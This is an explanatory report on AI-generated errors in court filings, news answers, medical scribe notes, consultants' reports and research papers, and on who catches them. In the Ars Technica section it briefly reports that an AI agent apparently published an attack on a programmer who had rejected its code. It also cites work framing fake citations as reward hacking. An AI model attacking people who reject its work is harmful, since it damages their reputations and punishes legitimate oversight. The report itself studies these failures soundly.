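Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, removed the access problem by giving each model a paragraph from a court opinion or brief, along with the cited page or case. The model then judged whether the source supported the claim. Verma corrupted about 2,750 real citations, sometimes by replacing the case with an unrelated one and sometimes by changing only the page number, so that the model saw a different part of the same judgment.

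The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. The table shows some of the results for court opinions.

| Model | Unrelated case caught | Wrong page caught | Sound citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
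| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

The models often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the right topic. If the tenant's lawyer cites a page about a landlord's duty to repair stairs, the page will mention landlords, stairs and repairs whether the judge imposed the duty or rejected it. Telling the models to check whether the cited page supported the claim helped them catch more errors but also made them flag more sound citations.

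Citing the wrong page of the right case is only a proxy for misusing a precedent, since the case may still support the argument on another page. Some of the planted errors may also not have been errors. Three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. But the gap between the two tasks is far too large to be explained by disagreement over labels.

GPT-5 appeared to do much better in the other study, where it caught 83.2% of misrepresented cases. That figure may overstate its ability, because many of the misrepresentations came from the 300 statements about what cases had decided. Since 86% of those statements were wrong, even a checker that rejected every one would have done well on them.

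These errors can be subtle. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a lawyer quoted an appeals court ruling as holding that courts may look only at the records a government agency had when it made its decision. The ruling contained similar words, but they introduced an explanation of why courts do look beyond those records in certain environmental cases. Only a careful reader would notice that the quotation was wrong and that the judge was making a different point, because the case was real and the page covered the right subject.

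Even the simpler check can fail if done carelessly. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) warns that an automated checker may confirm a case's name after one search without checking that the volume and page number belong to it. Affable's lawyer made a similar mistake when he offered a similarly named case as proof that *Himmelstein v. Comcast* existed.

### What lawyers have to verify

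Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who submits a document certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Failla, following an earlier appeals court decision, held that lawyers must at a minimum read the cases they rely on. So Affable's lawyer would have broken the rule even if his explanation had been entirely true. He also couldn't defend himself by saying he didn't know the citations were false, because he either knew they probably would be or deliberately avoided finding out.

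Some newer rules focus on invented cases. In 2026, New York's state courts adopted a model rule that judges can apply in their own courtrooms. It requires people to review AI-assisted filings carefully and ensure they contain no fictitious material. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes another 2026 rule, which requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. Looking up every case largely meets these requirements, but it doesn't show that the cases support the argument.

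The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, is more flexible. Its Formal Opinion 512 says the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task, and lawyers may check less when earlier tests give them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, objects that evidence of this kind barely exists. To decide how much to check, a lawyer would need to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely she is to notice them. He found official documents telling legal aid organisations to measure their own error rates, although they are among the least able to do so. An office that checked 100 AI-drafted letters and found no errors still couldn't rule out an error rate of 3%.

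This evidence is needed even for specialist tools. The UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Omissions are a problem in the courts too. Williams cites a New York judge who complained that AI-written filings leave out decisions the court must follow. A lawyer could read all 60 cases in such a brief, find that each supports the argument, and still lose because of another case that the chatbot left out.

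### When checking costs too much

Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds verification costly. The table shows how they apply to the tenant's lawyer and her 60-citation brief.

| Option | What it means for her |
|---|---|
| Decline the task | The tenant has to find another lawyer |
| Do without the chatbot | 40 hours of work |
| Use it only for parts she can check | She finds and reads the cases, and the chatbot puts the tenant's letters in date order |
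| Use it and verify everything | 36 hours of checking, which saves 4 |
| Use it and verify part of the work | 16 hours if she confirms that every case exists, checks every quotation and reads only the 20 most important cases, which saves 24 |

The last option saves the most time, but it leaves 40 cases unread. If each has a 1% chance of not supporting the argument, there is about a one-in-three chance that the brief misuses at least one. Williams warns that lawyers could be liable under some of these options, and this one seems to conflict with their duty to read every case they rely on.

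She could also cite fewer cases. Failla wrote that if Affable's lawyer could not verify a citation, he should not have used it. With 20 cases, the tenant's brief would take 20 hours by hand, or 12 hours to check if a chatbot wrote it. That saves eight hours, twice as many as before, because the chatbot saves ten hours of drafting however many cases she cites, while each citation adds six minutes of checking that she wouldn't need if she had found the case herself. A shorter brief might be less persuasive, but a judge can read it more carefully.

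Fines alone give lawyers little reason to read everything. At $400 an hour, the full check of 60 cases costs $14,400, while a quick lookup of each costs $400 in total. The Louisiana lawyer paid a $1,000 fine, and Sugar reports fines of $1,500 and $3,500 from August 2026. A lawyer who was certain to receive a $3,500 fine would still save money by skipping the full check, though not by skipping the lookup. Concern for the client and the threat of professional discipline, a damaged reputation or a fee award like MacMull's give lawyers considerably more reason to do the full check.

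### People without lawyers

Legal Reader reports that about 60% of the American cases involve people who represented themselves. New York's rules on frivolous filings apply to people who represent themselves as well as to lawyers, and courts do punish them. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2026), an appeals court decided that a father who had cited AI-invented cases in his appeal should pay a sanction.

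These litigants often can't do the checks that courts expect. Liu and colleagues note that the official federal records system charges by the page and that commercial databases routinely bill up to $100 per search, so looking up ten cases could cost $1,000. Asking another chatbot is free but unreliable. Sugar describes a man who consulted four AI platforms and still filed four fabricated citations.

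Free access to court decisions would make checking easier. Canada has a single free database that covers all its courts, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that confirming a case takes only a simple search. But access doesn't guarantee that people will check. When the database of false-citation cases listed 1,116 from the United States, it listed 173 from Canada, which has only about an eighth as many people. Canada's number may be high partly because false citations are easier to expose there.

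For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no help. Williams cites research that low-income Americans don't get enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems. A careful lawyer is therefore the wrong baseline for a tenant who can't afford one. If she doesn't respond to an eviction suit, she may lose automatically, so even a response with a bad citation could be better than none. AI can also make otherwise incoherent filings readable, though some judges say it has improved the organisation and not the arguments. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI legal writing.

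Other people bear the risk along with the tenant. Her opponent may have to pay a lawyer to refute an invented precedent, and the judge has to spend time on it that other litigants need. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge and court staff may be the only people able to catch the error.

A chatbot is safer for her when it works with facts she already knows. She can compare a draft account of the accident with her letters to the landlord, and would notice a wrong date for her first complaint. She doesn't know the precedents well enough to check them this way. A court could help by automatically looking up the cases in her filing when she submits it, since software finds most invented cases. But free databases have gaps, so if a search fails, the court should ask her for a copy of the case rather than conclude that she made it up.

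## Who catches AI errors in the news?

An opposing lawyer has a reason to expose a false citation in a court filing, but a news story has no such opponent. If a newsroom uses AI to produce the story, an editor should catch any errors before publication. If a reader asks ChatGPT about the news instead, no editor sees the answer. Only the reader can catch a mistake, which is hard because she asked about something she didn't know.

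### How assistants answer questions about the news

Much of the evidence on AI assistants comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

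The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing and context, and on whether it presented opinions as facts or wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster. They called an inaccuracy "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader, and applied a similar test to the other criteria. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

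| Assistant | At least one significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant issue with quotations, among answers that had any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34% instead of 45%. But Gemini was no less accurate than the others. All four assistants had significant inaccuracies in 18% to 22% of their answers.

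Error rates varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The assistants often combined reports from different dates. Copilot told one Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. Assistants therefore seem least reliable on fast-changing stories, when readers have the most reason to ask about them. The study may understate this problem, because the broadcasters had to choose their questions well in advance and so were less likely to include developing stories.

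### Why 45% is not a hallucination rate

Many of the issues behind the 45% were problems such as missing links or too little background, rather than false or unsupported statements. Only 20% of answers had a significant inaccuracy, so the journalists found no significant inaccuracy in more than half of the answers with a significant issue. Some of these would still count as hallucinations under Fan and colleagues' definition, because the cited source didn't support the claim. But the sourcing figure also includes answers that cited nothing, so it can't be converted into a hallucination rate either.

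The study also counted answers rather than individual claims, and each answer contains many claims. If an answer contains 20 claims and errors are independent, an error rate of 1.1% per claim would put at least one error in about 20% of answers.

The raters were journalists at public broadcasters, which want more control over how AI companies use their work, so they had an interest in the result. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one over another, but not from being harsh on all four. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's material where possible, which may have caused sourcing problems that ordinary users wouldn't see. But some errors probably went uncounted, because the project teams rechecked the issues that journalists had rated significant but apparently not the answers that journalists had passed. The journalists also didn't rate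 human-written news by the same criteria, so the study can't show whether an assistant is less accurate than the article a reader would otherwise have found.

The models have also changed. By October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model behind free ChatGPT in the study, with a version of GPT-5. The assistants were probably improving before that. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, though the questions and some product versions were different. The share with significant inaccuracies fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

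The 45% doesn't apply to AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. The researchers left these out because Google often didn't show one for current news questions.

### Do readers check the answers?

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of a large international survey, found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines.

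The Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) explains that only 4% of survey respondents say they regularly click through largely because most respondents don't use chatbots for news. Only 9% of people in the surveyed markets do, so the 4% implies that roughly two in five of these users say they regularly click through.

This is better than 4%, but still weak protection. People may overstate how often they click, and about half of those who click through say they want more detail, which is not the same as checking. Suppose 40% of users checked every answer and caught every error, while the rest never checked. If 20% of answers had a significant inaccuracy, about 12% of the answers people read would still mislead them. Real checking is far less thorough. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that a single answer could take several hours to check, and hardly anyone will spend that long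 checking a chatbot's answer about the news.

Assistants could reduce the need for checking by declining to answer when they are unsure, but they declined only 17 of the broadcasters' 3,113 questions. Chatbot users are also more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots (44% compared with 17%, according to the Reuters Institute).

Errors in chatbot answers are less likely to be reported than errors in articles. Suppose one reader in 1,000 would notice and report a particular mistake. If the mistake is in an article with 10,000 readers, someone will almost certainly report it. A chatbot's answer has one reader, so the chance of a report is 0.1%, and the next person who asks may get the same false answer.

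### How a paraphrase became a quotation

Even a newsroom with editors and many readers can miss an error that takes seconds to check. On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. Shambaugh had rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent had then apparently published an attack on him. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the story included quotations that it attributed to Shambaugh's blog but that he had never written.

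Benj Edwards, one of the story's two authors, took responsibility. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards said he was working in bed with a fever and tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him work out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. Shambaugh had earlier guessed, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that a chatbot might have made up the quotations because it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI systems.

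Either way, searching the blog post for the quoted words would have exposed the problem. Edwards, his co-author (who Edwards says had no role in the error) or any editor who handled the story could have done this. Asking Shambaugh would also have worked, but he says Ars Technica didn't contact him. As at Sullivan & Cromwell, a written AI policy didn't prevent the error, because nobody did the check. Edwards's knowledge of hallucinations as the site's senior AI reporter didn't prevent it either.

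Shambaugh found the false quotations himself when he read the article. He was well placed to catch them because he knew what he had written, but he saw the article only after publication. If it had misquoted someone who never read it, the error might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Where other newsrooms' checks failed

Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism*, a running list of newsroom failures, that The New York Times made a similar mistake when it published an AI-generated summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation. Such a quotation can be false even if the summary is accurate, and an editor can easily miss the error because a good summary sounds like something the politician would say.

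Invented books should be easier to catch. The Chicago Sun-Times printed an AI-generated summer reading list that included books that don't exist, one of the examples in Goforth's *24 Recent Articles about AI & Journalism*. Looking up each title would have exposed the fake ones, just as looking up a court case exposes an invented precedent.

News outlets sometimes discover fake authors through checks outside the editing process. Tobitt describes how the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by a fake author and suspected nothing until the author sent an invoice under a different name. Wired caught another fake freelancer in the same way. Global News' *AI ‘journalists’ start to appear in Canada* describes a third supposed freelancer, whose work Canadian outlets removed after learning that he appeared not to be a real person. He had refused a video call with an editor in Turkey.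 These cases are mainly about deception, and each may involve a human fraudster. But they suggest that editors rely heavily on how well an article reads, and AI-written text usually reads well.

Like the database of court cases, this list can't show how often checking fails. AllSides' *How News Sources Are Using AI* (2026) cites an estimate by University of Maryland researchers that nearly 10% of news in American newspapers contains some AI-generated text, so a short list of scandals could mean either that editors check very well or that most errors go undetected.

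Checking also takes time that some newsrooms don't allow. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that the reporter writes more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes per story for both writing and checking. This pace doesn't prove that the stories are wrong, but it leaves time to check little more than a quotation or two.

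### What a correction can't fix

A false quotation can damage someone's reputation even if the rest of the story is accurate. Ars Technica falsely quoted Shambaugh as warning that false claims about a person can become part of a "persistent public record". The warning applied to his own situation. He had already wondered how another AI agent searching for his name would interpret the original attack, and now such a search could also find the false quotations.

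Ars Technica retracted the story, apologised to Shambaugh and, according to Harrison Dupré, fired Edwards. But a retraction does little for people who have already read the story. If 20,000 people read a false claim and 5% of them see the correction, 19,000 may still believe it. When 404 Media's reporter followed the link to the article, he got an error page. Removing a story protects new readers, but someone who returns to a missing page can't tell which parts were false.

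Some publishers change a story without saying so. CJR, a magazine about journalism, reports that the Sacramento Bee removed a line from an article produced with an AI tool after someone noticed an error in it. The paper didn't publish a correction, apparently against the policy of its owner, McClatchy. A McClatchy executive disputes this account, saying that journalists had confirmed the article was factual and that an editor made the change because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Either way, the paper didn't tell people who had read the first version that it had changed.

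A chatbot user is even less likely to see a correction. In the EBU and BBC study, ChatGPT said that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. The BBC article it cited made clear that the new investigation had begun while his appeal was under way. The BBC journalist who rated the answer called it materially unfair to the police and said it would lead to an editorial complaint. After such a complaint, the BBC can correct its own articles but not the answers ChatGPT has already given.

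When an AI summary misreports a BBC story, readers may blame the BBC. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. The broadcaster can therefore lose readers' trust even when its own reporting is careful, and AI companies have less incentive to prevent errors because they don't take all the blame.

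### Uses that a reporter can check

AI is much easier to justify when a reporter confirms each finding before publication. Suppose she has 100,000 leaked documents and an AI system flags 200 as possible evidence of bribery. She can read all 200 in a few days, and even if most flags are wrong, she won't print a false accusation if she relies only on documents she has read and understood. But she can't claim that there were no other bribes, because the system may have missed some.

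Transcription is similar. An AI transcript of a two-hour interview may contain mistakes, but the reporter can listen again to the few sentences she wants to quote. Translation is harder to check, because a reporter who can't read the original needs someone who can, at least for the passages her story depends on. Readers face the same problem. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news do so partly to translate it into their preferred language. An imperfect translation could be much better than none for someone with no other way to read a story, but she is unlikely to notice a mistake.

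Edwards's original plan to use a tool that would pull exact quotations from a source was also sensible, because ordinary software can confirm that a quotation appears there word for word. That check would have stopped the false quotations in his story, but it wouldn't catch a real quotation attributed to the wrong person. In the EBU and BBC study, ChatGPT misquoted Volodymyr Zelensky as calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". Those were his economy minister's words, and the source ChatGPT cited had attributed them to her.

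## What happens when AI errors enter medical records, consultants' reports and research papers?

Medical records, consultants' reports and research papers last for years, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about the news may forget the answer by evening. People who had no part in writing these documents use them to prescribe drugs, change policies and plan experiments. The harm from an AI error in one of them depends heavily on how long the error goes unnoticed.

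### From a consultation to a medical note

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Software separates the speakers' voices and transcribes the speech, and then a language model turns the transcript into a note with sections for symptoms, examination findings and treatment. According to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, some scribes can also fill in the patient's electronic record. The doctor should correct the draft before signing it.

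Both the speech recogniser and the language model can introduce errors. The speech recogniser may transcribe a drug's name incorrectly. The language model then has to select what is clinically relevant, which *For the record* describes as a matter of judgment. It may leave out an allergy or add something nobody said.

Suppose an AI scribe wrongly records that a patient has diabetes. Her next doctor will probably assume a colleague made the diagnosis. He may order tests she doesn't need, or mention diabetes in a letter to a specialist, who adds it to the hospital's records. The diagnosis now appears in two sets of records, as though two doctors had confirmed it. An invented negative finding can be worse, because a doctor who reads that a colleague found no lumps may not look for any.

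### Whisper's invented sentences

Some of the early evidence comes from a test of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these additions harmful, for example because they described violence or included made-up associations between people.

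*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper invented more text when recordings had long pauses. In another study it cites, one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Medical consultations have plenty of silence, such as when the doctor is examining the patient. The 1% figure is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from older software and covers only the transcript, not the note that a language model then writes from it.

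### Errors per note

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report on a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes or an instruction to start aspirin that the doctor never gave.

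The hallucinations were more often serious than the omissions. The physicians rated nine of the 41 hallucinations as serious, compared with seven of the 64 omissions. If the sample was representative, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error before correction. The true number could be higher, because the physicians counted only the errors they noticed.

A newer study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), found errors in a larger share of notes. It put the same 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that AI models upheld on review, under instructions to reject any finding they could reasonably dispute. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still had an examination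 section describing the patient's rash.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied some of the details they invented. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked samples of the findings and agreed with 32 of 33.

But the error rate depends on the reviewer's standard. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of the strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were counted as containing an error, depending on the standard. The difference between the 11.5% from Davis and the 31.3% from this study therefore doesn't show that scribes got worse between 2024 and 2026.

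The unit used to count errors matters too, as it did for chatbots' answers about the news. Fox and colleagues cite a study by researchers with ties to a vendor, in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If errors were independent, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would still contain at least one.

Doctors also record things that never happened. Fox and colleagues cite another vendor's study, which found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes of the same consultations. On those figures, switching to the scribe adds 11 notes with a hallucination per hundred, rather than 31. The vendor had an interest in the result, though.

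Buyers don't always give accuracy much weight. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 AI scribes after testing them on two simulated consultations. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented information, such as "no masses found". Accuracy made up 4% of a vendor's score, and a vendor could have scored zero for it and still won approval. Having a presence in Ontario made up 30%.

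### Do doctors correct the drafts?

The Davis physicians left about 15% of notes unedited, according to the vendor's data on 960 notes. They weren't necessarily careless, since they had no complaints about 68% of the drafts they rated. They changed 9% of the words in the typical note, but a doctor can reword several sentences and still miss a wrong dose. Taylor and colleagues didn't measure how many serious errors remained in the signed notes, which is the figure that matters most to patients.

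Absurd errors are probably the easiest to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch for "plant care". In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with a camera recorded simulated medication histories and got only 2% of 2,160 details wrong, but one error was recording a prawn allergy as no known allergies. That entry looks normal, so the doctor would have to remember the conversation to correct it.

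A patient knows her own allergies, so she may be the person most likely to notice an error in the note, if she ever sees it. Healthwatch England began its research on AI scribes because patients had complained that scribes were causing errors in their records (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 scribes are in use. Fortune (2025) describes a British patient whose record contained a false diagnosis from an AI tool, apparently because the practice failed to correct the tool's output before adding it to the record.

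According to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, about 5,000 Ontario physicians use AI scribes, and officials there say they have received no reports of patient harm linked to them. This is some evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but much weaker evidence against delayed harm. If a scribe leaves out an allergy and the patient is harmed three years later, nobody may think to connect the harm to the scribe.

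### The time that scribes save

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. For every eight scheduled hours, adopters cut their documentation time by 16 minutes more than the others did. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis that found a moderate reduction in workload, though the underlying studies were generally of low quality.

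If a doctor sees 20 patients in eight hours, a saving of 16 minutes is 48 seconds per patient. Spending an extra minute checking each note would take more time than was saved, so the verification-value paradox applies to doctors as well as lawyers.

The cardiologists with the "plant care" error spent about 30% less time on documentation per visit. They also found that they made more eye contact and listened better because they weren't typing. But *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no change in patients' satisfaction scores. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank quoted by Healthwatch England, says very little is known about what the saved time makes possible. If doctors use it to see more patients, a fair comparison should include the care those patients would otherwise have missed.

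### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 the Australian government hired Deloitte, one of the world's largest consulting firms, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte's 237-page report, dated 4 July 2025, cost A$440,000.

The report cited two books that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, never wrote, and an article by Carolyn Adams that doesn't appear to exist. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney. A journalist raised these errors in an enquiry of 22 August, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. The most serious invention was a quotation from a federal court judgment.

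Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law, found the errors. He told the Associated Press that he became suspicious at once because he had never heard of one of the books attributed to Crawford, and its title seemed outside her field (Castanet, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*). He alerted the media, and the department learned of the problem from a journalist seven weeks after the date on the report.

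In a letter that the Department of Finance released, Deloitte explained that its staff had used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte (2025) later apologised and admitted that it hadn't followed appropriate review and oversight processes, so it is unclear how thorough the review was. The AI tools could change what the report presented as evidence even when formatting citations, and people may have been less careful because that sounds like a low-stakes job.

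The department asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of its fee. The Department of Finance told the Senate that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the total fee, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Greens, a political party that wanted a full refund.

### Did the recommendations depend on the invented sources?

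Deloitte said that its corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations, and the department kept both. Deloitte's claim is plausible for the parts based on the analysis of computer code, because Deloitte used a separate AI tool for that work, with the department's approval, and blamed the false citations on later publishing tasks.

But if a recommendation stays the same when its sources are removed, those sources did little to support it. Rudge said the report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy". Readers who took the footnotes as evidence were misled even if the recommendations were right. The invented quotation is harder to excuse, because Deloitte was reviewing whether the system followed the law, and it misstated a court case to a government that relied on its advice.

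Even so, the report's main findings were useful to Deloitte's critics. Deloitte could not assure the government that the system complied with the law, and the Greens cited this when they called for an end to payment suspensions, of which there were nearly 350,000 in the first three months of 2025. Rejecting the whole report because of its false footnotes could therefore have hurt the people the system penalised.

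Correcting the report took much longer than finding the first errors. In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, Tadros and Karp (2025) counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes in the October 2025 version. The department replaced that version too, in February 2026, to make further corrections, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*.

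### Reports that no client ordered

In May 2026 EY, another large firm, withdrew a report on loyalty programmes that its Canadian consultants had published to promote their cybersecurity business. The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations* reports that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, had found invented data and a citation of a McKinsey report that doesn't exist. According to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*, 16 of the 27 sources EY cited did not exist and another four were doubtful.

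EY said that the report was not connected to any client work. That limits the direct harm, but it also means that no paying client had a reason to check the report. Similar accusations followed against KPMG (Moon, 2026, *A report on the benefits of AI*) and PwC (TechRadar, *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*).

The evidence for AI's benefits in consulting comes largely from the firms. Raconteur cites a survey by their British trade association in which 76% of respondents said they used AI for research and information gathering. The association's chief executive says that early tasks in a project now take much less time, but she gives no measure of the time saved or of whether clients get better or cheaper advice. Formatting the citations with AI probably saved Deloitte a few days of work at most, and it cost the firm almost A$100,000.

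### Fabricated references in research

GPTZero also found the fabricated citations in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025. The company sells software that detects such problems, so it benefits when they look widespread. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* takes its count from GPTZero's analysis, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding.

Other researchers have found hallucinated references elsewhere, though. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a computing education conference, confirmed cases rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counts about 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences. Raconteur cites a study in *The Lancet* that found a twelvefold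 rise in the frequency of hallucinated citations in biomedicine between 2023 and early 2026.

These counts come from different methods and can't be combined into one rate, but they make it unlikely that GPTZero invented or greatly exaggerated the problem. Anyone can also check GPTZero's findings by searching for the cited papers.

### Why peer review passed them

Reviewers at NeurIPS probably missed hallucinated references because checking takes so much work. Many of the reviewers study language models, so ignorance of hallucinations can't be the reason. The conference received 21,575 submissions. If each had 50 references and each lookup took a minute, checking them all once would take about 18,000 hours. Reviewers also have less reason to check because one suspicious reference seldom decides whether a paper deserves acceptance.

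About 1% of the accepted papers contained fabricated citations, so someone who reviewed five of them would have had roughly a one-in-twenty chance of getting even one that did. A reviewer could therefore go years without checking citations and never learn that the check was needed.

False references can also look more convincing to people who know the field. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example that named four prominent scholars of computing education, who had not written the paper or anything else together that year. A reviewer would recognise the names and might assume she had missed the paper. Rudge caught Crawford's supposed book because the title didn't fit her work, but he might not have caught one with a more plausible title.

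A false citation leaves a claim without the support it appears to have, even if the paper's experiments are sound. Other authors may then copy the reference without looking it up. GPTZero's researchers warn of the same danger from consultants' reports, which look authoritative and are easy to find online.

AI can be very useful in research when someone checks its work. Fox and colleagues had models examine 5,898 suspected errors in scribes' notes. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 490 hours. Clinicians checked small samples, and their findings gave good reason to trust the errors that the models confirmed. However, the physician judged that all nine suspected errors that the models had rejected in one sample were real, so the models' strict standard left out some genuine mistakes.

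### How soon the error shows

Suppose each person who reads a document has the same chance d of catching a particular error, and whoever catches it corrects it for everyone. The average number of people who rely on the error first is

(1 − d) / d

If half of readers would catch an error, an average of one person relies on it before someone catches it. That average rises to 19 people if one in 20 readers would catch it, and to 999 if only one in 1,000 would. Real readers differ, and corrections don't reach every copy, so these figures are simplified, but they show why it matters so much whether readers check.

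| | Medical records | Consultants' reports | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could notice | The doctor who signs; the patient, if she sees the note | The client; outside experts, if it is public | Authors, reviewers and readers who look up the source |
| How soon | Minutes if the doctor checks, perhaps years if not | Seven weeks in Deloitte's case | Often after publication, if ever |
| What a correction can't undo | Treatment already given or missed | Decisions already based on the report | Copies of the reference in later papers |
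| Who has a reason to look | The patient, and a doctor with little time | A client or critic; hardly anyone for a marketing report | Few people beyond those who study or sell detection |
| Reported benefit | About 16 minutes less documentation per eight hours | Faster research and drafting, by the firms' account | Analysis that would take people hundreds of hours |

Of the three kinds of document, medical records are where the benefit of using AI is best measured and where its errors are most dangerous. Unlike the other two, medical records describe someone who already knows many of the facts and can catch some of the errors. A patient can tell her doctor that she doesn't have diabetes, but she can't spot a wrong dose if she never knew the right one.

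Deloitte's errors came to light fairly quickly because the report was public, the subject was controversial and an expert happened to read the footnotes. The department had accepted the report without finding the errors. If the report had been confidential, Rudge would never have seen it, and the government might still be relying on a quotation falsely attributed to a judge.

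## Which safeguards limit the harm from errors that remain?

Neither Deloitte nor the department that hired it caught the invented quotation, and any organisation that can't afford to check everything will miss some errors. It can still reduce the damage by having the AI system decline doubtful questions, running a second pass to look for mistakes, or restricting what the system may do without permission. The law can also make someone pay for the harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it.

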